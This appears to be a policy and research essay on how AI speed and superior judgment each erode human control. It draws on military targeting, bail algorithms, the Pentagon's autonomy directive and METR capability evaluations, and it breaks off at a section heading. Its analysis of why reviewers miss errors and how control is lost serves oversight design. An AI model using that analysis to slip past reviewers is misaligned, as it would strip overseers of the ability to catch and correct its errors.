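The US military officially holds that people and AI together will outperform either alone. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, reject this for intense, fast-moving warfare. They argue that people who have to approve every decision will fall behind and then improvise. Officers might bundle many small decisions into a single approval, accept recommendations without checking them, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. In a tightly connected system, one officer's shortcut can cause failures elsewhere. Hill and Gerras think people may still believe they are in control while machines make the decisions.

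Vaccaro and colleagues' results support part of this argument. They show that when a system outperforms a person, adding that person often lowers performance, even without time pressure. They do not show that the officers' shortcuts would cause cascading failures. Hill and Gerras illustrate that claim with a television comedy about a chocolate factory and testimony about Israeli targeting, but offer no experiment to test it.

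Their three shortcuts also do different kinds of damage. If the machine really does choose better, an officer who approves everything adds a delay without making the choices worse, but commanders and the public wrongly believe someone is checking. An officer who secretly changes the settings can make the choices worse. A force could avoid both problems by deciding openly which decisions need approval, though it would then have to admit that a machine makes the others.

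### Rare cases

A system can be accurate on average and still get most unusual cases wrong. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 cases are ordinary, with an error rate of 1%, and ten are of a new kind, with an error rate of 60%. The system makes about 16 errors, so its overall accuracy is above 98%. If the reviewer from the earlier example checks every case, only about 11% of their rejections are right. If they check only the ten new cases, on average about five rejections are right and fewer than one is wrong. A person can therefore be valuable for reviewing unusual cases even when having them review every case is useless.

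Human review of exceptions is a safeguard only if the exceptions are recognised and the reviewer is good at judging them. People may do no better than the machine when neither has seen anything similar. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which teams of people and AI did not outperform the AI alone on unfamiliar examples in three difficult tasks. An organisation should therefore test its reviewers on rare cases before relying on them.

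### Information the system lacks

The bail judges who beat the algorithm had useful information that it lacked. People can also help by making different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases in which groups combining people and AI models made better diagnoses than either alone, because their errors partly cancelled out.

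*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining a person's judgment with an AI's. In the usual arrangement, the person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This avoids the weakness in step 2, because nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good.

The paper's model shows when this works. For a yes-or-no question, suppose that people are right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The arrangement is right with probability

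h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

Suppose two people and an AI answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and their errors are independent. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the majority is right about 93% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the majority is right only 95% of the time, so adding the people makes the result worse. The crossover is at 94%, which is the chance that the two people are right when they agree with each other. Once the AI is more accurate than that, the people should not overrule it even when they both reach the opposite answer, unless they have information it lacks. Better procedures can keep human judgment useful for longer, but only until the AI becomes accurate enough that adding people no longer improves the result.

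### Whose goals count as right

Accuracy also depends on what someone chose to measure. A bail algorithm predicts misconduct, but detaining more people to prevent crime means jailing more people who would have committed none. *Man and machine* explains that judges differ over whether it is worse to release someone who commits a crime or to jail someone who would not have. A judge's override that looks mistaken by the algorithm's measure may therefore reflect a reasonable difference in values.

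The problem is more serious if the system's aims differ from those of its users. The override calculation treats errors as accidents, but a system with a different goal will err where the two goals conflict. Suppose that purchasing software aims only for low prices. It may agree with its managers on 97% of orders and choose suppliers who save money by neglecting safety for the rest. Better judgment would help the software find such suppliers. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 analysis that human involvement can be worthwhile when an AI does not align with human values, even if the person doesn't improve on its measured performance.

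The risk that the software will miss unsafe suppliers is a strong reason to want a human check, but it doesn't make the check effective. A reviewer who can't follow the software's reasons may miss those suppliers too. Separate evidence, such as factory inspections, would help more than a second reading of the software's recommendation.

### Responsibility for the decision

Requiring a named person to approve a machine's decision also makes that person answerable for it. If a hospital sends the wrong patient home on its software's recommendation, the family can ask the doctor who approved the discharge to explain it, and the hospital can find out whether the doctor ignored a warning. This accountability can justify requiring approval even when approval doesn't improve the average decision.

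But advice from a machine can weaken this responsibility. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions that judges made with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the algorithm has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. People may therefore defer to a machine even when they trust their own judgment more, because they expect less blame for a mistake they share with it than for one they make alone.

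## Which of the two weakens human control more

Four different programs could run the gates of a large dam. The engineer on duty wants to keep the reservoir full for the dry season without flooding the town downstream, and has the authority to overrule any of the programs.

The simplest program proposes one schedule a day for releasing water, and its schedules are about as good as the engineer's. A faster program has no better judgment but adjusts the gates every second. A program with better judgment proposes one schedule a day, and for years its schedules have turned out better than the engineer's. The last program adjusts the gates every second and does it better than any engineer could. The table shows which of the three conditions for control still hold in each case.

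| Program | Time to intervene | Understanding needed to spot an error | Willingness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither faster nor wiser | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Faster but no wiser | Lost | Survives, but often comes too late | Survives |
| Wiser but no faster | Survives | Weakens | Weakens |
| Faster and wiser | Lost | Weakens | Weakens |

The faster program opens the gates too far at 3 a.m., and the water reaches the town before the engineer reads the log the next morning and sees the mistake. The engineer has all day to study the wiser program's schedule, which would empty a third of the reservoir during a dry week. The program may have noticed melting snow that the forecasters missed, or one of its sensors may have failed. The engineer can't tell which, and was wrong the last three times they disagreed with the program.

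"Survives" means only that the program itself doesn't remove the condition. People can also lose control of a machine that is neither fast nor wise. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, some people changed their answers to match AI advice that was no better than chance. Before the strike on the school in Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data, and an organisation that ignores warnings would have a control problem with any software.

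### Taking each advantage away

One way to compare the two causes is to remove one and see whether humans regain control. For the fast program, that means keeping the gates still until the engineer approves each change. This restores the engineer's control if river conditions allow the delay.

That result is partly true by definition, because a speed advantage is one that disappears when both sides have the same amount of time. In practice, the value of a pause depends on whether an organisation can tolerate the delay and knows how to use it. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second halt gave buyers enough time to return to the futures market. The standby rule for Patriot launchers in Iraq also created a kind of pause, but it failed because an officer misjudged what an order would do.

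The test for the wise program is to give the engineer unlimited time. Whether that helps depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. A mathematician who could never have found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof can still check it step by step, so time restores control over whether to accept it. Time doesn't help with the dam, because the engineer can't learn in March how much rain will fall in May, however long she studies. Chess is in between. A correspondence player can follow any single line of moves to its end but can't follow enough of them to overrule the program, even with five days to think.

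The comparison is indirect because the evidence on pauses comes from markets and missile batteries, while the evidence on unhurried review comes from chess and courtrooms. A direct test would plant errors in the output of systems that differ in accuracy and vary how long reviewers have to find them. If lack of time is the main obstacle, reviewers should catch many more errors with more time, whichever system they are checking. If the AI's superior judgment is the main obstacle, extra time should soon stop helping with the most accurate systems.

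### The case against speed

Speed already takes decisions away from people, even without advanced AI. In 2003, a Patriot crew had one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, at a time when no machine could interpret a confused airspace better than a trained officer.

Speed also removes human control when the system has poor judgment. Deferring to a wiser system at least gives people better decisions most of the time, whereas a mediocre system that is too fast for them makes mediocre decisions before they can correct them. If the system is faulty, people may watch it do damage that any of them would have prevented with another minute.

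Anyone who slows down alone may also lose to a rival who doesn't. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes this argument about drones. A Ukrainian or Russian strike with one drone typically occupies three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and CSIS expects future wars to produce more data and faster decisions than human operators can handle. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every autonomous system it sends into battle.

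On this view, intending AI only to support people does little to protect human control. American commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish AI that supports the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it, but this distinction holds only while the person using the AI can keep up with it.

The pressure may be weaker than this suggests, since CSIS itself says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end. Competition is also a reason to worry about both speed and judgment, because a company that ignores a better forecast will lose money to one that follows it, even if both work slowly.

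### The case against judgment

Many of the most important decisions have no urgent deadline. A defence ministry may take five years to choose a fighter aircraft, and a government may debate a strategy for months. An AI gains influence over such decisions mainly through better judgment, because speed adds little when there is time to deliberate. If software has predicted costs, delays and enemy plans better than the ministry's own staff for ten years, an official will need a very good reason to ignore it.

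These slow decisions also shape the fast ones. Procurement officials choose whether a weapon has an automatic mode, and strategists choose how many targets a campaign should hit each day. An AI that guides those choices influences how much time operators will have to decide, even if it never controls a weapon.

Military planners have started asking AI to decide broader questions. Clark, an analyst who directs a defence centre at the Hudson Institute, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners used to get help with working out how to blow something up, "which is pretty simple".

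Better judgment also removes the reason to object. An engineer who can't keep up with a fast program knows it and can complain to the managers, but if the engineer agrees with the wise program every day, neither the engineer nor the managers have anything to complain about. Because nobody has to give up control at any particular moment, there is no occasion to refuse.

The main weakness of this argument is that people defer less readily than it implies. The bail judges kept overriding a more accurate algorithm, and the West Point cadets often rejected correct advice. Good machine judgment seems to make refusal less useful well before it makes people less willing to refuse, so for a while people may keep a form of control that makes results worse.

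### How soon control goes and how hard it is to recover

When the AI's advantage is speed, people can lose control in an afternoon, when someone switches a system to automatic. They can often regain it just as quickly by switching the system back.

Recovery is harder if the damage is permanent, if a rival will exploit the delay, or if the people who used to do the work have gone. In one Army corps, Maven reportedly let 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000. The commander could still order it switched off, but most of the targeting work would then stop because there would be too few people to do it.

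People lose control more slowly to a system with better judgment than to a faster one, because they usually stop questioning a system only after it has a long record of success. Regaining control takes more than switching the system off, because someone has to show that the system is wrong in a particular case. The people best able to do that may have retired or lost practice, although the evidence on loss of skill is mixed. A minister who wants to restore human judgment for its own sake must also defend to the public results that are worse on average.

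Speed is the bigger problem in most systems that people struggle to control today. Judgment is probably the bigger problem in the long run, because being able to pause a machine is useful only if somebody wants to pause it. Supervisors who distrust a fast machine will look for a way to slow it down, but if they trust its judgment, they may remove the pause to save time.

### When trust permits speed

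Trust and speed can reinforce each other. Managers who see a system do well under close review may decide that the review wastes time and let the system make more decisions without adding reviewers. Reviewers then see a smaller share of its work and miss more errors. If managers take the lack of reported errors as proof of reliability, they may speed the system up again.

Suppose a system errs in 10% of its decisions. Its reviewers can check 100 decisions a day and catch 80% of the errors in them.

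| Decisions per day | Decisions checked | Errors made | Errors found | Errors found as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.08% |

The system's error rate has not changed, and it now makes a hundred times as many mistakes a day, but a manager who looks at the last column will conclude that it has become a hundred times more reliable. If the reviewers picked their cases at random, the manager could find the true error rate by dividing the errors found by the number of decisions checked, which gives 8% in every row.

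The illusion works only if errors can go unnoticed. When a Patriot missile destroyed an American jet, everyone found out, and the Air Force immediately restricted the crews. But if a list of suspected militants includes a wrong name, the people who oversee the software may never find out. The cycle is therefore most dangerous where the victims of an error can't easily complain to the organisation that made it.

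American policy after the first weeks of the Iran campaign resembles the early part of this cycle. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made Maven a formal Pentagon programme, which normally brings more stable funding. In May, Stanley (2026) testified for the Pentagon to the House Armed Services Committee that the campaign was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare. Stanley treated it as settled that the technology works and said the question was now how to extend it to more than three million users.

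The Pentagon may have private figures that justify this confidence, but it has not published an error rate for the campaign. A Royal Australian Air Force summary also reports expert warnings that the Pentagon lacks the staff, test facilities and evaluation methods to verify such systems independently.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If an AI acts too fast for people to oversee it, the remedy has to give them more time or let them decide in advance. People who defer to the AI's judgment need evidence that doesn't come from the AI, or a reason to speak up.

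| Remedy | How it would work at the dam | What it restores | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The program may change the gates only as often as the engineer can check | Time | A flood leaves no time for checking |
| Preset bounds | The program may release only so much water an hour without approval | Control in advance | Something happens that nobody foresaw |
| Mandatory pause | The program stops when a sensor gives an odd reading | Time | The engineer restarts it without looking |
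| Independent check | Someone reads a river gauge that is not connected to the program | Understanding | The gauge has the same fault as the sensors |
| Trained dissent | A second engineer has the job of arguing against the schedule | Willingness to refuse | Managers punish objections, or objecting becomes a routine |
| Audit of outcomes | Staff compare past schedules with the floods and shortages that followed | Knowledge of when to trust the program | The results take years to appear |

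A remedy for speed can be useless against good judgment, and vice versa. If the engineer defers to the wise program, a mandatory pause won't change the decision. An independent gauge doesn't help when the fast program leaves two seconds to respond, because the engineer won't have time to read it. A program that is both fast and wise needs both kinds of remedy, and the organisation has to secure the time first, because checking and arguing are slow.

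Dissent works best if it starts before the machine's answer can influence anyone. The second engineer could write a schedule from the weather data without seeing the program's. If the two schedules differed widely, the engineers would have a specific disagreement to investigate. Managers could also plant a faulty schedule every few weeks and reward whoever catches it. This would keep people in practice and measure how well the review works. The reward matters because most objections to a good system are mistaken, so people may stop raising them without it.

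Audits work well for fast systems because the necessary sample does not grow with the number of decisions. If auditors check 300 decisions at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, whether the system made ten thousand decisions or ten million. If they overlook one error in five, they need to check about 375 for the same confidence. But an audit happens after the fact, so it can't prevent the first bad decision from flooding a town. Auditors also need to measure results, because if they only ask whether a decision looks sensible, they will have the same trouble as the reviewer.

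### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely confuse the directive's categories. No revised text appears to be public, so the latest available version is the one from January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

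That version requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy before the 2023 revision.

The directive deals with speed mainly through preset bounds. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them.

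Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks don't need this senior approval, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and an operator can intervene. These weapons can't wait for permission to fire, but the exemption makes approval lighter for some of the weapons that leave people the least time to act. The Department of Defense still requires testing and training for them.

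The directive does less to prevent deference. It calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and for operators who understand a weapon's limits. But it applies only to weapons, which would seem to leave out software that only recommends targets. A weapon also counts as "semi-autonomous", and avoids the senior review, if software finds and prioritises targets but an operator keeps control over which ones to attack. The definition doesn't depend on how often the operator refuses, so a weapon could avoid the review even if its operator approved every suggestion after a glance.

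CSIS wants the revised directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, and says it should apply to any military AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would close part of the gap. But CSIS's proposed definition still refers to software that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which, read literally, excludes an AI adviser if a human signs off on every recommendation.

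The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. This could support audits, but the definition doesn't require correction before harm occurs. The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption, and it directs agencies to provide the most advanced models "without delay". A week after it appeared, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would respond if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgment.

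### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, completed on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow supervision, let operators intervene or stop them, and include a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. These requirements mostly address speed, but operators can stop a system only if they have time to act.

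Other parts of the draft would help with deference. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use those records to find out whether people had approved bad recommendations. Reports of near misses are particularly useful because they reveal errors before anyone dies. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

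The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would clearly stop a machine from launching by itself, but it is less clear whether it would cover a machine that advises a president to launch. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that another senator had proposed. Axios reported in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) that a separate bipartisan bill from July would also put human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, but would exempt missile defence.

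Oliverio reported that witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval might not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions. Critics at the hearing warned mainly that the speed of targeting could outpace people's ability to authenticate what the machine had found. But their doubt about approval also applies when people defer to the AI's judgment, because a law that requires a signature doesn't give the signer more time or better information.

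An Air Force officer writing for The Washington Institute in November focused on judgment and argued that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. That is the right skill, but a training course can teach it only if someone knows which situations the machine handles badly. The failure records in the Senate's draft would be one way to identify those situations.

### The UN talks

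International rules matter most for the part of the speed problem that comes from competition, because an agreement can bind both rivals at once.

Negotiators have made slow progress towards such an agreement. In November 2026, 128 countries met in Geneva under a UN-backed convention on conventional weapons. Nearly 100 of them had supported negotiating a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. "Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer,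 the Brazilian ambassador, whose country and six others had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules.

The talks concern weapons that could kill without human control, so even a strict treaty would mainly address speed and delegation. It could forbid drones from choosing their own targets, but it would be much harder to write a rule that stops generals from always agreeing with their software, even when they have plenty of time and read its recommendations carefully.

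## How capability evaluations should account for speed

A rate limit or a pause is easier to set if someone knows how fast a system acts and how much worse it performs when it slows down. Capability evaluations, the tests that AI companies and outside groups run on new models, are the obvious way to measure both. Their most widely quoted result is a number of hours, but it doesn't measure how fast a system acts.

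### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
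2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the horizon.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is eight hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a two-hour one.

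The time horizon is closest to a score under a paused clock, because its formula leaves out the time the agent takes. METR's runs have a time limit, but within it an agent that finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes all day. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the agent's setup and the company that runs the model. Extra copies don't raise the horizon either, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

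GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. By then the test had too few hard tasks to measure the best models well. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

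METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

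The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) calculated in March that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Many of the human times are also estimates. METR (2026) had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and Faisal reports that most of those in the new suite are estimates.

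Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

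Horizons look much shorter in everyday work. Google, in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI have published data on how their models handle tasks from inside the company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and the longer horizons were extrapolated rather than measured. But METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people score their work as a whole than when software checks it.

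The November update included some tasks that software can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Opus 5.5 came closest and was rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Such tasks matter for oversight because people often take a long time to check work that software can't score.

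### Scores at several deadlines

An older METR benchmark, *RE-Bench* (2024), did time the AI. Wijk and colleagues gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training program run faster. When each side had two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

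Most of the agents' lead came from speed, since it disappeared with extra time. They could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but gained less from each additional hour. The agents would have looked better than people on a benchmark with only the two-hour limit, and worse on one with only the 32-hour limit.

Those agents ran on models from 2024, so the experts' advantage over longer periods may well have disappeared. METR has since added RE-Bench tasks to its time-horizon suite, where the horizon doesn't reflect how long the AI takes.

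METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by two of its researchers, returns to plotting scores against time. The pilot randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

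That speed-up may have little to do with how quickly Fable 5 writes. A model also saves hours if it suggests the right change first. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would also need to record how long each model ran and how many attempts it made. The pilot covered a single task, but a research manager can use the figure it produced more easily than a difference in scores.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

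The speed threshold that drew the most attention in late 2026 concerns the pace of AI research. Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). Naam describes this as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a companion study estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they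 had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) also has a threshold for the pace of research. One sign of its highest risk level for self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The British government's AI Security Institute used METR's approach in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), rating cyber tasks by how long they take human experts.

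Research pace is worth tracking because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to test each one. But the pace could double because the models run faster, the company runs more copies, or the models choose better experiments, and these causes call for different kinds of oversight. A hospital also could not use measures of research pace to work out how many pharmacists it needs to check a model's prescriptions.

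### Running the same tasks on different clocks

An evaluation that accounts for speed should first run the same tasks with the clock paused and with it running. RealtimeBench, in which the slower of two models led only while the games were paused, is a good template. Pan and colleagues kept the starting positions, instructions and legal actions the same and changed only the clock, which they paused or ran at normal, 1.5 times or double speed. The drop in score when the clock is running measures how much delay hurts a model's performance.

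The evaluator also has to measure the right interval. Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, the wait for the model's answer, from action age, the time from when the model observes the game to when its action takes effect. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. But the answer took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so the snake moved down a square before turning left and hit a fatal decoy.

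Outside games, action age includes any wait for approval. If a model answers in half a second but its proposal waits three minutes in a supervisor's queue, the situation may change before the action is taken. A live test of a system with a human in the loop should include that wait.

In many tasks, such as writing a program or a contract, the environment doesn't change during the work. For these tasks, evaluators can use a series of deadlines instead of a live clock. They record the best result after ten minutes, an hour and eight hours, and do the same for people if the budget allows.

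### Testing a range of action rates

A single cap on the action rate can make speed look decisive or irrelevant, depending on where the evaluator sets it. When DeepMind varied AlphaStar's cap, the agent's performance improved greatly as the cap rose from a tenth to half of the standard allowance, but almost not at all beyond that, up to the full allowance. Evaluators should therefore test several rates, from well below human speed to no limit, and publish all the scores. The action rate at which scores level off is also a good starting point for choosing a limit for the deployed system.

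A limit on the average still allows bursts. An agent with 120 actions a minute could use all of them in the two seconds that decide an auction. Network engineers face the same problem with data traffic and solve it by limiting the burst and the average together. In any period of t seconds, the agent may take at most

N = B + r × t

actions, where r is the long-run rate per second and B is the extra allowance for a burst. With r at 2 and B at 5, the agent gets up to seven actions in one second, 15 in five seconds and 125 in a minute. Raising B while keeping r fixed shows how much of the system's lead depends on bursts.

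The results should state whether the agent trained under the time limit, because practice can make a large difference, as it did for the small language model that trained on Snake with the clock running. An outside evaluator usually can't retrain a company's model, but can tell the model about the limit and let it practise.

### Time, cost and copies

A customer in a hurry can pay for faster servers or more copies of a model, so a score measured at one price is weak evidence of how well the model would do with a larger budget. Evaluators should report how the score changes with elapsed time, total cost and the number of copies.

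Copies are hard to predict from a single run. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of ten copies had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. METR's results suggest that real copies do much worse. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten copies of that agent would solve little more than two-thirds of the tasks, because they tend to fail on the same ones.

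The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a successful attempt. If a person picks one of the ten at random, the chance of success is still 50%. An evaluator should therefore report both how often at least one copy succeeds and how often the system's final answer is right.

Prices can also reverse a comparison. In the live RealtimeBench games, GPT-6.1-sol cost about 51 cents per task, while Jev, which was faster and scored higher, cost about one cent. A user could run Jev 46 times for the price of one GPT-6.1-sol attempt.

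METR leaves out completion times because they depend on the setup, but an evaluator can publish the setup alongside them: the hardware or hosting company, the serving speed, the reasoning setting, the tools and the date. The record should include response times for the slowest 5% of responses as well as the average.

With a count of the tokens written, readers can estimate the time on other servers:

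time = tokens written / tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools

An agent finishes in 28 minutes if it writes 60,000 tokens at 50 a second and waits eight minutes for its tests to run. On servers that generate tokens ten times as fast, it would finish in ten minutes, because the tests would still take eight.

### Measuring what reviewers can catch

Evaluators also have a review bottleneck. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should in theory take about a day, but that the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Some of the delay comes from broken tasks and restarts, and some comes from people having to check runs in which the agent may have cheated.

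A test with planted errors could measure the same bottleneck for a system's future supervisors. The best errors to plant are ones the system made earlier that were later discovered. The evaluator randomly assigns reviewers to different output rates, from no time limit to the system's full speed, and reports the highest rate at which they still catch an agreed share of the errors, such as 80%.

The number of errors that get through each hour is

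missed errors = R × e × (1 − c)

where R is the number of outputs per hour, e is the system's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch at that rate. At 100 outputs an hour, an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 80%, reviewers miss one error every two and a half hours. If the output doubles and the catch rate drops to 60%, they miss 1.6 an hour. Twice the output has let through four times as many errors.

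Such a test needs thousands of outputs. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 errors. If 1% of the outputs were wrong, the reviewers would have to read 25,000 outputs to see that many. Planting errors to raise the share to 5% reduces the total to 5,000, but it probably also makes the reviewers more alert than they would be at work. Comparing them with a smaller group who see errors at the natural rate would show how large this effect is. The sessions should last a whole shift, and the reviewers should have the software they would use on the job, including any AI assistant.

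### Two systems with the same score

The results below are invented. Two AI systems propose new routes for trains after a breakdown, and three dispatchers review the proposals. The systems' scores run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the clock paused | 80 | 80 |
| Score with the clock running, no review | 74 | 55 |
| Time for one copy to produce a proposal | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
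| Proposals per hour, using five copies of A and one of B | 600 | 12 |
| Errors per 1,000 proposals | 50 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught at full speed | 30% | 34% |
| Share of errors caught with no time limit | 90% | 36% |
| Errors missed per 1,000 proposals at full speed | 35 | 33 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 proposals with no time limit | 5 | 32 |
| Score with the clock running, when each proposal waits for an untimed review | 62 | 51 |

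A standard benchmark with a paused clock would give the systems equal scores. A test of the dispatchers at full speed would also show little difference in the share of errors they miss. But they miss system A's errors because they have only 18 seconds per proposal, and system B's because they can't see what is wrong even with 15 minutes.

The railway can fix the problem with system A by giving dispatchers more time to review each proposal. If a careful review takes three minutes, the railway would need 30 dispatchers to keep up with 600 proposals an hour, or it could limit the system to the 60 an hour that three dispatchers can handle. The last row shows that when system A waits for review, its score falls by 12 points, but the dispatchers miss 5 errors per 1,000 proposals instead of 35. Managers can use these figures to decide whether waiting is worthwhile, which they couldn't do with the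 paused score alone.

Slowing system B loses four points and achieves almost nothing. Its dispatchers need another source of evidence, such as a simulator that runs each proposal and checks for trains that would meet on the same track. System B is safer for now, with one missed error every two and a half hours compared with 21 an hour for system A, but only because it produces so little.

### When speed changes after the test

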